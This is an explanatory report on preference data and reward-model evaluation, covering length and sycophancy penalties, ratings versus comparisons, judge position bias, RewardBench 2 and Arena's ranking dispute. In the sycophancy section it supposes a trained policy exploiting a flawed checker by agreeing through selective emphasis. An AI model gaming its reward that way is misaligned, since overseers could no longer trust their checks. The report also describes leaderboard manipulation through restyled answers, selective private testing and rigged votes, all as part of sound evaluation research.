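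Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction that adjusts a reward model's scores for length after training. It cut the average correlation between score and length across a whole set of answers from 0.32 to 0.04, but a correlation across prompts can vanish because opposite effects cancel out. Best-of-$n$ sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever its direction. With one of the models, best-of-$n$ accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

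They prove that even an evaluator who knows the true quality of every answer can't tell from any score computed on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or made the reward worse. A correction's effect also depends on which answers the policy tends to write. They advise running best-of-$n$ or a short training run with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy together. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence this test requires. The test requires extra training runs, and it can't detect a shift to an unmeasured feature.

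For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the earlier example of flattering answers, the penalty at $\beta = 0.5$ would be 0.86, although those answers scored lower on average (computed here). Applying the penalty requires a program that can tell whether an answer endorses the user's view and whether that view is false. If the program makes systematic mistakes, the policy may learn to exploit them, for instance by agreeing through selective emphasis instead of openly. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy that the model had before training. The researchers did not test the penalty in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$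 sampling.

### Other judges, or later judgement

When confident or agreeable answers fool annotators, the labels themselves have to change. For factual questions, giving annotators the means to check answers seems more promising than asking them to be careful. In the Skywork study described earlier, annotators with search and other tools improved the reward model far more than those who saw only the answers. Checking makes each label slower and more expensive to produce, and it doesn't help with tone. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o's tone, but that kind of impression is hard to turn into thousands of labels.

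Delayed judgement would mean asking users whether an answer still seems good after they have acted on it. This could expose flattery that felt pleasant at the time. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction follows this reasoning, but neither account gives results. The method is also hard to use in practice because satisfaction after several weeks reflects hundreds of answers and much that has nothing to do with the model, so it is weak evidence of which answer deserved the credit. Labels would also arrive after the policy had changed.

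Having someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers costs less. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, it should also reduce the influence of the user's own false beliefs, although independent annotators may share a common misconception or favour the more supportive reply out of politeness. They also know less about what the user wanted. A team with labels from both prompt authors and independent annotators could test the conjecture directly by training one reward model on each set and comparing how the two models score corrections of false beliefs.

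## How does the feedback format change the result of an evaluation?

Two policies can seem very different in quality when judges compare their answers, but about equal when judges rate each answer separately. Bansal and colleagues found this in their 2023 study and called it evaluation inconsistency. This is separate from the disagreement between ratings and comparisons in the training labels, because the policies stay the same and only the format used to judge them changes.

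### Two policies judged in two formats

The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts from four public test sets, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Crowdworkers then compared each selected answer directly with one from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model that served as the reference. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the higher rating counted as a win. A tie in either format counted as half a win.

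An answer picked at random from the 64 won 33.9% of direct comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to this baseline.

| How people judged | Policy trained on ratings | Policy trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that an evaluation favours the policy trained on the same feedback format. The policy trained on comparisons gained about twice as much as the policy trained on ratings when the evaluation used comparisons, but slightly less when it used ratings.

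The human results only partly support that conclusion. A win rate near 40% on 553 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the rating-trained policy's 0.7-point lead under ratings could easily be due to chance. The comparison-trained policy's 5.9-point lead under comparisons is about equal to the 95% margin for a difference between two such win rates, which is 5.8 points if they vary independently (computed here). The true margin is probably a little smaller, because both policies answered the same prompts and were compared with the same reference answers.

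The better evidence is that the comparison-trained policy's lead shrank by 6.6 points when the feedback format changed. This is still uncertain, because a change calculated from four independent win rates has a margin of error of about 8 points (computed here).

With ratings, the lead shrank because one gain fell by more than half while the other hardly changed. More ties or more careless labels wouldn't explain this, because they pull every win rate towards 50% and so shrink both gains in proportion. If ratings had halved every difference, the gains would have been about 2.7 and 5.6 points, and the comparison-trained policy would still have led. If the uneven change isn't chance, people valued different qualities in the two formats.

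### Do differences between the reward models explain it?

The two reward models differed in training loss and amount of data as well as in label format. By our calculation, dropping ties would have left about as many comparisons as there were ratings, but each comparison covers two answers.

Either difference could make one policy better than the other. Neither easily explains why the better policy depends on how people judge, since a policy that is better in every respect should lead in both formats. The researchers still checked three variations, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge:

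- They replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward models with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model of an older type.
- They kept RoBERTa-Large but converted the ratings into comparisons, so that both reward models used the Bradley-Terry loss. This discarded the 57% of pairs with equal ratings.
- They had each of the original reward models pick the best of 64 answers to 5,000 training prompts, then fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers. Each fine-tuned model wrote a single answer to each test prompt.

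The table shows the comparison-trained policy's lead over the rating-trained one in percentage points (computed here from the published win rates).

| Test | Judge | Lead under comparisons | Lead under ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | 5.9 | −0.7 | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa-Large | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.4 | −5.7 | 9.1 |
| Ratings converted to comparisons | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.3 | −4.0 | 6.3 |
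| Fine-tuning on selected answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.3 | −1.0 | 2.3 |

Each policy led every time when evaluated in its own feedback format, and also in a breakdown by three of the four prompt sources. The second variation is the most useful because the pattern held when both reward models had the same loss. The effect was small after fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers train models than choosing among 64 answers.

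These tests don't confirm the result independently, because they all used the same GPT-3.5-Turbo labels and two of them used the same comparison-trained policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged policies that had learned from its own labels. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons would learn its preferences in those comparisons, including its mistakes, and the evaluation would then score those mistakes favourably. The human evaluation avoids this overlap, but its results are statistically weaker.

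The study therefore gives good reason to expect that the feedback format can change the size of a lead. The evidence that each format favours its own policy is reasonable when the same AI model labels and judges, but weak when people judge. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

### Which format is easier to mislead?

A team needs to know which format to trust if the two disagree about which policy is better. Tripathi and colleagues argue for ratings when an AI model is the judge. In their rewriting test, described earlier, style changes reversed far fewer preferences in ratings than in comparisons.

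The researchers also tested whether style could hide a real fault. They had GPT-4 write answers that followed three formatting instructions, and worse answers that broke one, two or all three. They then made the worse answers more assertive and asked two open models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, to judge only the formatting. Before this rewriting, the models identified the better answer in both comparisons and ratings, most reliably when the worse answer broke several instructions. Afterwards, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of ratings hardly changed. Telling the models to be objective and ignore length did not prevent the drop in comparison accuracy.

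A third test showed that a developer could exploit this to climb a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models using their answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked all six again. The three models rose considerably when the ranking was based on comparisons, and the changes were smaller when it was based on ratings.

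Ratings placed GPT-4 among the three lowest-ranked models, although most other evaluations placed it well above models such as Alpaca-13B. The rating-based ranking was stable but probably wrong. Resistance to irrelevant changes is only valuable if the judge also responds to relevant ones. For example, a judge that gave every answer a 5 could never be misled by style, but its ratings would be useless.

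Rating two images separately can fail to show which one is better. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rate AI-generated images separately on two benchmarks of image pairs. The two images got the same rating in 41% of pairs on one benchmark and 57% on the other. With half credit for ties, the ratings agreed with the benchmarks' preferences 54.6% and 53.5% of the time. The paper also reports 66.1% and 64.5% agreement for the same model, apparently from direct comparisons.

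Training can close much of this gap. Bai and colleagues trained the model to write a list of criteria for each image before rating the image, then trained it further on preference pairs. Ties fell to 12% and 21%, and accuracy rose to 68.4% and 63.9%. Excluding ties would raise those accuracies to 71.2% and 67.9%, so two judges' accuracies are comparable only if both evaluations counted ties the same way.

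Together, the two studies suggest that comparisons make AI judges more sensitive to small differences between answers, including those the judges should ignore. Ratings are therefore reasonable for checking whether an answer meets a stated requirement, and comparisons for separating answers that differ in small but important ways. The evidence is limited to a few open models. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models because they had a strong position bias and because the researchers couldn't see the probabilities behind the models' verdicts.

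Comparisons can also contradict one another. Using answers from UltraFeedback, Tripathi and colleagues found that in 10.8% of samples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. The 70-billion-parameter version did this in 7.6% of samples. When the judges ranked three answers at once, replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of samples. Separate ratings can't produce either problem, because each answer is rated without reference to the others.

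### When the verdict depends on the order

An AI judge may choose a different answer when the order of the two answers is reversed. GPT-3.5-Turbo often did so in the 2023 study, and newer small models also have this problem. The table gives results from Bai and colleagues for three models that judged pairs of images, apparently edited according to an instruction. The last column is this report's own calculation.

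| Judge | Accuracy, averaged over both orders | Verdict changed with the order | Accuracy when the verdict held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

At 54.7%, Qwen3.5 changed its verdict slightly more often than random choices would. The accuracy figures give no sign of this, because the 9-billion-parameter model was right 51.3% of the time in one order and 51.5% in the other. As Bai and colleagues point out, a pair whose verdict changes always contributes one right answer and one wrong one. If $f$ is the share of such pairs and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest, then

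$$\text{average accuracy} = (1-f)\,a + \tfrac{f}{2}$$

Solving for $a$ gives the last column. The two more accurate models were right equally often when their verdicts did not change, and the larger one was more accurate overall because its verdicts changed less often. Even when the 9-billion-parameter model's verdict did not change, it was only slightly more accurate than guessing.

The order in which a judge sees two answers can badly distort a win rate. Suppose a new model would win 40% of its comparisons if they were judged on quality alone, but in 44% of cases the judge ignores the answers' content and picks whichever comes first. The table shows the win rate under different procedures, as calculated for this report.

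| Procedure | Measured win rate |
|---|---|
| New model always first | 66% |
| New model always second | 22% |
| Random order, or both orders with half credit for changed verdicts | 44% |
| Both orders, dropping changed verdicts | 40% |

Randomising the order removes the advantage of being shown first, but the win rate still moves towards 50%, so a real difference looks smaller than it is. Dropping verdicts that change when the order is swapped gives the right result here only because the judge's lapses did not depend on the answers. In practice, verdicts change more often on close pairs, and dropping those pairs makes the difference between two models look larger.

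Showing each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgements, but developers such as NVIDIA still do it. Rating each answer separately avoids the problem and takes far fewer judgements when there are many answers. Rating 16 answers takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 in both orders.

### How RewardBench tests a reward model

Teams also evaluate reward models directly, usually by checking whether they score the better of two answers higher. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the creators of RewardBench, the benchmark behind several results in earlier sections, took many of its pairs from existing evaluations such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval and checked the labels by hand. They added adversarial pairs, pairs of correct and faulty programs, and safety prompts that a model should either refuse or answer. *Sailing by the Stars*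 (2025), a survey, describes RM-Bench, also mentioned earlier, as a test of whether a reward model's scores reflect subtle changes in content but not changes in style.

By 2025, the best reward models scored above 90% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. The benchmark's prompts also came largely from evaluations that developers use to test finished policies. A reward model trained on those prompts can do well on both RewardBench and those evaluations without being good at judging new answers.

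*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six parts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers checked that none of the prompts appeared in twenty common evaluations.

| Part | Prompts | How the researchers separated good and bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | A model answered slightly altered prompts, which produced off-topic answers |
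| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges had to agree that an answer was accurate or inaccurate |
| Safety | 450 | An AI judge applied rubrics, and people checked every example |
| Mathematics | 183 | They took a majority vote over answers, then checked each item by hand |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Ties | 102 | They wrote questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow |

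In the first five parts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on RewardBench. In the ties part, the reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Without that condition, a reward model could score one right answer, such as "red", far above another, such as "green", for no reason, and training would then make the policy's answers less varied.

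Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the new format, in which a reward model must rank the good answer above three bad ones instead of one, although Malik and colleagues take the drop as a sign of difficulty. A model that ranks the good answer above any single bad one 94% of the time would rank it above all three only 83% of the time if its errors were independent (0.94³, computed here).

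Format also affected the scores of AI judges on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues asked each judge to pick the best of four answers and, separately, to rate each answer alone. They reported each judge's higher score, so the published scores for two judges may come from different formats.

The top model in the results, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on the focus part but only 66.3% on precise instructions. The average weights each part equally regardless of how many prompts it has, so one prompt in the ties part counts almost five times as much as one in the focus part.

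Researchers still used the benchmark in 2026, but not always in its original form. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) asked AI judges to choose the best of four answers, so it left out the ties part, where questions have several right answers. It also set aside 100 prompts from each of the other five parts for developing its method, which left 1,263 for testing (computed here). Because of these changes, its average isn't comparable with the original one.

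### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

A benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model only if a better score leads to a better policy. Malik and colleagues tested this for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning, and got very different results for the two.

For the first test, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven evaluations, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The researchers then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in that quality (0.87², computed here). The benchmark's factuality section was the best single predictor. RewardBench 2 and this test are much alike, since both measure how well a reward model scores the right answer highest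 in a small group.

The 113 models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Such a correlation doesn't show that a model scoring 78% is a better choice than one scoring 76%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* even found that, among the top models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies after reinforcement learning, though that was in 2024 and on the original RewardBench.

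For the second test, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model by PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine evaluations. The model scored 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Weak reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score made little difference beyond a moderate level of accuracy.

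The origin of the reward model mattered more. When the reward model and the policy started from different models, training often failed to improve the policy at all, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the problem, and other benchmarks predicted the outcome of PPO just as poorly.

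One reason may be that a benchmark doesn't test the reward model on the policy's own answers. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model. The experiment covered one 8-billion-parameter policy, so better scores may stop helping at a different point for larger policies.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

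Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known evaluation based on public preferences. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. The scores belong to whole language models instead of single answers, and Arena reports them on the Elo scale used in chess. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores of two models, the expected share of votes for A is

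$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points should win 51.4% (computed here). The fit can place two models on one scale through the opponents they share, even if voters never compared them directly.

Ranks on the leaderboard take uncertainty into account. As of October 2024, a model's rank was one plus the number of models that were statistically better, according to *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024). A model could therefore rank first without being clearly better than every other model. Suppose three models score 1500 ± 8, 1495 ± 8 and 1482 ± 6, and one model counts as better than another only if its whole range is higher. The first two models share first place because their ranges overlap. The third ranks second, although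 two models have higher scores, because only the first is clearly better.

Visitors could also filter the votes in more than 20 ways, for instance to see only coding prompts or prompts in French. These filters help readers with a specific use in mind, but they also give developers more rankings in which to claim first place.

Because voters may favour long or heavily formatted answers, Arena introduced a style adjustment in 2024. It adds the difference in style between the two answers, $d$, to the Bradley-Terry model:

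$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\, d$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's score before conversion to the Elo scale, and $\gamma$ is the effect of style. The fit estimates them together. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B. The left-hand side is then 0.41, or 70 Elo points. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the remaining lead is 18 points, and A would win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length (computed here).

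Like the length corrections discussed earlier, the adjustment may remove part of a real advantage. It also covers only the features that someone chose to measure, and flattery and false confidence are harder to count than length and headings.

### The dispute over Arena

In 2025, Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena's policies had distorted its rankings. Their findings, as summarised in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), include three unequal practices:

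- Some companies privately tested many versions of a model before release and published only the best result.
- Arena showed proprietary models to visitors more often than open ones, which gave their developers more data.
- Arena removed open models from the site more often.

Singh and colleagues concluded that these practices led to "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality". They acknowledged that running such a site takes a lot of work, and suggested that some of the problems had built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies. They sent their recommendations to Arena before publishing.

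Arena disputed the charge of unfairness, replying that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing and that some simply chose to submit more than others. This addresses the complaint about access, but not the statistical problem that picking the highest of several scores inflates the result. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 15 points better than it is (computed here). Testing twenty versions raises that to about 19 points.

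New votes on the released model would remove this error, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. But the developer could still release whichever version best suits Arena's voters, which is the other advantage of private testing. That version may also be better for other users, but the score can't show whether it is.

A few votes can also decide a close ranking. If two equally good models meet $n$ times, the difference between their win counts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, so a lead is statistically significant at the usual 95% level once it exceeds about $1.96\sqrt{n}$ votes. Removing that many of the leader's wins, plus one, would reverse the order. The table shows how few votes this is (computed here).

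| Votes between the two models | Smallest significant lead | Share of votes to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 196 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

With more votes, Arena can detect smaller differences between models, but a smaller share of the votes then decides their order. Statistical significance protects against random variation in who votes, but not against a small group of voters who all favour the same model, whether they are enthusiasts, bots or a developer's staff. In a real leaderboard, votes in comparisons with other models also affect the scores, so an attacker has more votes to target than this example suggests.

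*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) considers accidental instability and deliberate manipulation together. It cites earlier work by Min and colleagues on raising a model's Arena rank with rigged votes. Arena has expanded beyond general chat to include separate comparisons for models that search the web and models that build web applications.

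*Why machines will still not rule the world* objects that Arena votes don't measure performance in long tasks with real consequences. A visitor who votes after reading two answers can't know whether the advice will work or whether the program will fail a week later. This objection is more convincing than the essay's broader claim that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That claim is too general, because a voter who knows the subject, or can run the code, can reward a correct answer.

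## How should a team collect and curate feedback on a fixed budget?

Suppose a team can pay for 10,000 judgements and wants a reward model for training a chat model. The ten steps below are in the order the team would make its decisions. The order matters because a team that finds a fault in its guidelines after the main collection has to buy the labels again. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the budget. Its numbers are illustrative, and the steps give the reasons for them.

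| Purpose | Design | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 100 pairs, two annotators, both formats, everything done twice | 1,200 |
| Evaluation set | 400 pairs, five labels each | 2,000 |
| First training batch | 3,400 pairs, one label each | 3,400 |
| Check on annotators | A second label for 400 of those pairs | 400 |
| Refresh | 3,000 pairs of the trained policy's answers, one label each | 3,000 |

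### 1. Define the intended use

The team should first write down who will use the model, for what kinds of prompts, and what the labels will train. The last of these affects which labels are useful. Best-of-$n$ sampling needs only the right order of answers, while training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between their rewards. Some pairs that work for DPO are of little use for training a reward model. The team also has to decide whose preferences count, since the mix of annotators can change which answer wins.

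The same document should list what to leave out. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues found that keeping mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered the score on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, by 2%. A program that checks the answer gives a more reliable reward for these prompts.

Prompts should also take the same form as those in real use. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had annotators hold conversations with its models and compare two answers at each turn. The conversations averaged 3.8 turns. A team that collects only opening questions will have no labels on later answers in a conversation.

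### 2. Write the guidelines and pilot them

Guidelines have to tell annotators what to do when one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. For the HelpSteer2 preferences, Wang and colleagues ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators had to search the internet when unsure of a fact, and could choose "slightly better" only if the answers were equal on the first two qualities.

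*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) instead had 16 annotators judge long research reports on four dimensions without fixed weights, to learn how people trade the dimensions off. A calibration exercise aligned the annotators' understanding of the dimensions but not their taste. Ranking the dimensions in a fixed order makes labels more consistent but builds the team's own priorities into them, so it suits accuracy and safety better than style.

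Annotators can interpret even careful definitions differently. In NVIDIA's published example of a "better" pair, both answers list valid benefits of renewable energy and one adds a point about the transition to it. Another annotator might well call that "slightly better". To find such ambiguities, the guidelines' author and a few annotators can label the same 30 to 50 pairs, discuss every disagreement and revise the guidelines until only disagreements about taste remain.

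Written reasons help in the pilot. Of the justifications NVIDIA collected, 7.6% never stated which answer was better, and some of those called the two answers equal, although the scale had no option for a tie. The reasons were less useful as training data. Reward models that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for those trained with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. The justifications averaged about 100 words, so a team on a small budget should probably ask for them only in the pilot and for a sample of comparisons afterwards.

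### 3. Try both formats on a small sample

Two annotators each compare the same 100 pairs and, on another day, rate the 200 answers one at a time in random order. A week later they repeat both tasks, which brings the total to 1,200 judgements. Using the same people for both formats avoids the main weakness in the human half of the 2023 study, and the repeats show how often people disagree with themselves. If the two formats agree with each other about as well as each agrees with its own repeat, the team can choose between them on cost. If they agree much less, the annotators are probably applying different criteria in each format, and the team has to decide which criteria fit the intended use.

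At the 2023 prices that Bansal and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5-Turbo, rating five answers to a prompt cost about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs of answers, each in both orders, cost about 13 cents. The ratings also imply a result for all ten pairs, but more of these results were ties. Per pair with a winner, ratings cost 0.7 cents and comparisons 2.4 cents (all costs calculated for this report).

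These figures don't show which winners were right. The prices are also out of date, but scoring $k$ answers still takes $k$ ratings, and comparing every pair still takes $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons. A team doesn't have to buy every comparison, and one pair from each of ten prompts will probably improve a reward model more than ten pairs from one prompt.

### 4. Choose the tie rule

It is safer to let annotators mark ties and to keep the raw labels, because a team can drop ties later but can't recover them from forced choices. The team can then decide at training time whether to code ties as 0.5.

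Discarding weak preferences can remove much of the data a team has paid to collect. Meta's annotators chose among four strengths, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and Meta trained only on the top two. In the HelpSteer2 data, dropping pairs whose average preference was zero or slight would have removed about 55% of the pairs (computed here). Discarding weak preferences makes more sense when the data is used to test models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested only on "much better" pairs because annotators had often reversed their slighter preferences.

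Annotators should have a separate option for "both are unacceptable", since it means something different from a tie. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's later dataset, a single vote for "neither response is valid" removed the pair. If each of five annotators chose that option by mistake 3% of the time, this rule would remove 14% of sound pairs (computed here). Requiring two such votes would avoid most of these losses.

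### 5. Choose the pairs

Meta and NVIDIA both paired answers from two different models, and NVIDIA drew on 17 models for HelpSteer3. Variety alone doesn't guarantee useful pairs, as the Allen Institute for AI found when it built the data for *Olmo 3* (2025). It replaced GPT-4o, the AI judge in its older pipeline, with GPT-4.1 and used newer models to write the answers. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks after DPO.

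| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 |
| Older dataset | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer answer models | 55.4 |
| Same, always including weak models' answers | 56.3 |
| Same, with the worst answer as the rejected response | 57.4 |
| Large model's answer over small model's, no judge | 57.6 |
| Last two combined | 60.4 |

The researchers suspect that the upgrade failed because the newer models were all good, which left little contrast within pairs. Combining the two sources helped most, but about two thirds (computed here) of the gain over the pairs without a judge came from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from two fixed models raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's average score by only about half a point. A team should therefore test such pairs on its own model before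 relying on them. The Olmo results also concern DPO, and a team training a reward model still needs close pairs.

A team that constructs pairs should check them for clues that give away the label. *RightDiff* (2026) trained partly on code pairs in which the worse program contains a deliberate bug. The makers of those pairs removed traces such as comments about the error, so that a model couldn't identify the worse program by its style. In the Olmo pairs, the clue was length. The chosen response was often much longer, so the researchers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data.

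Meta also asked annotators to improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. This gives a ranking of three answers, with the improved answer better than anything the models wrote at first. But editing takes far longer than choosing, so it suits topics where all of the model's answers are poor.

When a team can label very few pairs, calculating which ones to label may help. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) selected 175 of 1,000 candidate comparisons using weights that favour informative ones. The resulting policy achieved higher reward at a given distance from the reference model than one trained on the first 175 candidates. The test used GPT-2, a very old model, on film reviews. Oh and colleagues found that with thousands of labels, random selection from a sensible mix is a strong starting point.

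### 6. Assign annotators, usually one per pair

Suppose each annotator gives the label that careful reflection would support 75% of the time. The team could buy one label for each of 10,000 pairs, or three labels for each of 3,333 pairs and keep the majority. The majority is right with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

A team can roughly weigh quantity against accuracy using $n(1-2e)^2$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $e$ is the error rate. This estimates how many error-free labels would contain the same information. The formula uses a square because random errors shrink the margin by which labels favor one response to $1-2e$ times its original size, and the number of labels needed to detect a margin is inversely proportional to the square of its size. All values below are this report's own calculations.

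| Plan | Pairs | Labels correct | Equivalent error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 10,000 | 75% | 2,500 |
| Two labels, and a third only if they differ | 4,211 | 84% | 1,990 |
| Three labels, majority | 3,333 | 84% | 1,575 |
| Five labels, majority | 2,000 | 90% | 1,258 |

Single labels are therefore a better use of the budget for bulk training data. This holds at any accuracy above chance, not just 75%, because the majority vote of three labels per pair retains only between a third and three quarters of the information that single labels provide. Training on all three votes instead of the majority helps only a little, raising 1,575 to about 1,670, because the three votes still cover only one pair.

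The measure rests on assumptions that can fail:

- **Errors are independent.** If all annotators make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 75% of the time, and three labels per pair are worth just 833. Single labels have the same bias, so the money is better spent on search tools or different annotators.
- **The pairs are close.** Take a group of similar pairs in which the first answer is truly better 90% of the time. Single labels are then worth about 1,070 error-free ones and triple labels about 810, so the advantage is smaller.
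- **New pairs cost nothing.** If writing a prompt and generating its answers costs more than about 1.25 judgements, three labels per pair become the better purchase. This could easily happen with prompts written by doctors or lawyers.
- **The reward model learns from similar pairs together.** A model that memorises each pair also memorises the wrong labels, and they no longer cancel out.

A team can't tell whether an annotator is careless if each pair has only one label, so the plan includes second labels for 400 pairs, spread over all annotators. Each annotator also needs to label enough pairs for the team to detect their habits. *ResponseRank* (2025) used annotator identity to interpret preference strength in MultiPref, which had 227 annotators. To simulate smaller datasets, it kept or dropped whole annotators, because sampling individual comparisons would have left some annotators with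 only one or two.

Some labels will be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of its 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. At the same rate, this team would lose about 1,550 judgements.

Screening can remove careless annotators, but it can also remove people with different views. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting annotators was agreement with its own researchers. That criterion is reasonable for factual questions, but on matters of taste it selects people who share the researchers' preferences. A screening test should therefore use pairs with a defensible right answer.

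### 7. Set aside an evaluation set

The team should choose the evaluation prompts before training and keep all pairs from the same prompt on the same side of the split. It must also remove training examples that are near-copies of evaluation items. Olmo 3 removed training examples that shared at least half of a test item's eight-word sequences, with exceptions for stock phrases.

Five labels per pair make sense here, even though single labels would be more efficient for only ranking two reward models. A perfect reward model would agree with only 75% of single labels but with 90% of five-label majorities, so scores against majorities are easier to interpret. With reliable labels, the team can also read the model's errors one by one, and it can see from the five votes which pairs people disagree about. Contested pairs should stay in the set with their vote shares, because dropping them would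 make every model look better. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points (computed here).

### 8. Train a first reward model and inspect it

If the team trains on the first batch before buying the second, it can correct its plan with almost a third of the budget left. Both NVIDIA teams found that one training pass over the comparisons worked best.

A useful first test is to train one model on half of the batch and another on all of it. If the second model is clearly better on the evaluation set, more labels of the same kind should help. If it isn't, the problem is probably the prompts, the pairs or a shared bias. The team should then break down the errors by topic, read the ones where the model was most confident, and measure how its scores vary with answer length on the same prompt.

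Adding prompts on a topic where the model is weak may not help. In the Olmo 3 experiments, adding code prompts lowered code scores, apparently because the extra pairs had too little contrast. More data can also hurt DPO. Performance on two benchmarks stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so the researchers treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

The size of the base model also affects the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on the same data, and RewardBench scores rose with size from 92.0 to 95.2. Style influenced the smaller models more, so a team that sees a style bias should try a larger base model before blaming its annotators. A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy, so the team should still do a short policy training run before making its final choice.

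### 9. Refresh with the trained policy's answers

The last 3,000 judgements go to answers from the partly trained policy, because the first batch becomes less representative of the policy's answers as training continues. Meta collected feedback this way in six rounds and made the prompts harder as the models improved. It trained each reward model on all the preference data so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a reward model benefits from a wide range of answers, whereas DPO on older batches would train the policy directly on answers that may be unlike those it now produces.

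A recipe can rely mainly on answers from other models. *Tulu 3* (2024) started with 96,911 pairs from other models and 19,444 pairs that included the model's own answers, then tested the effect of adding each further source of prompts.

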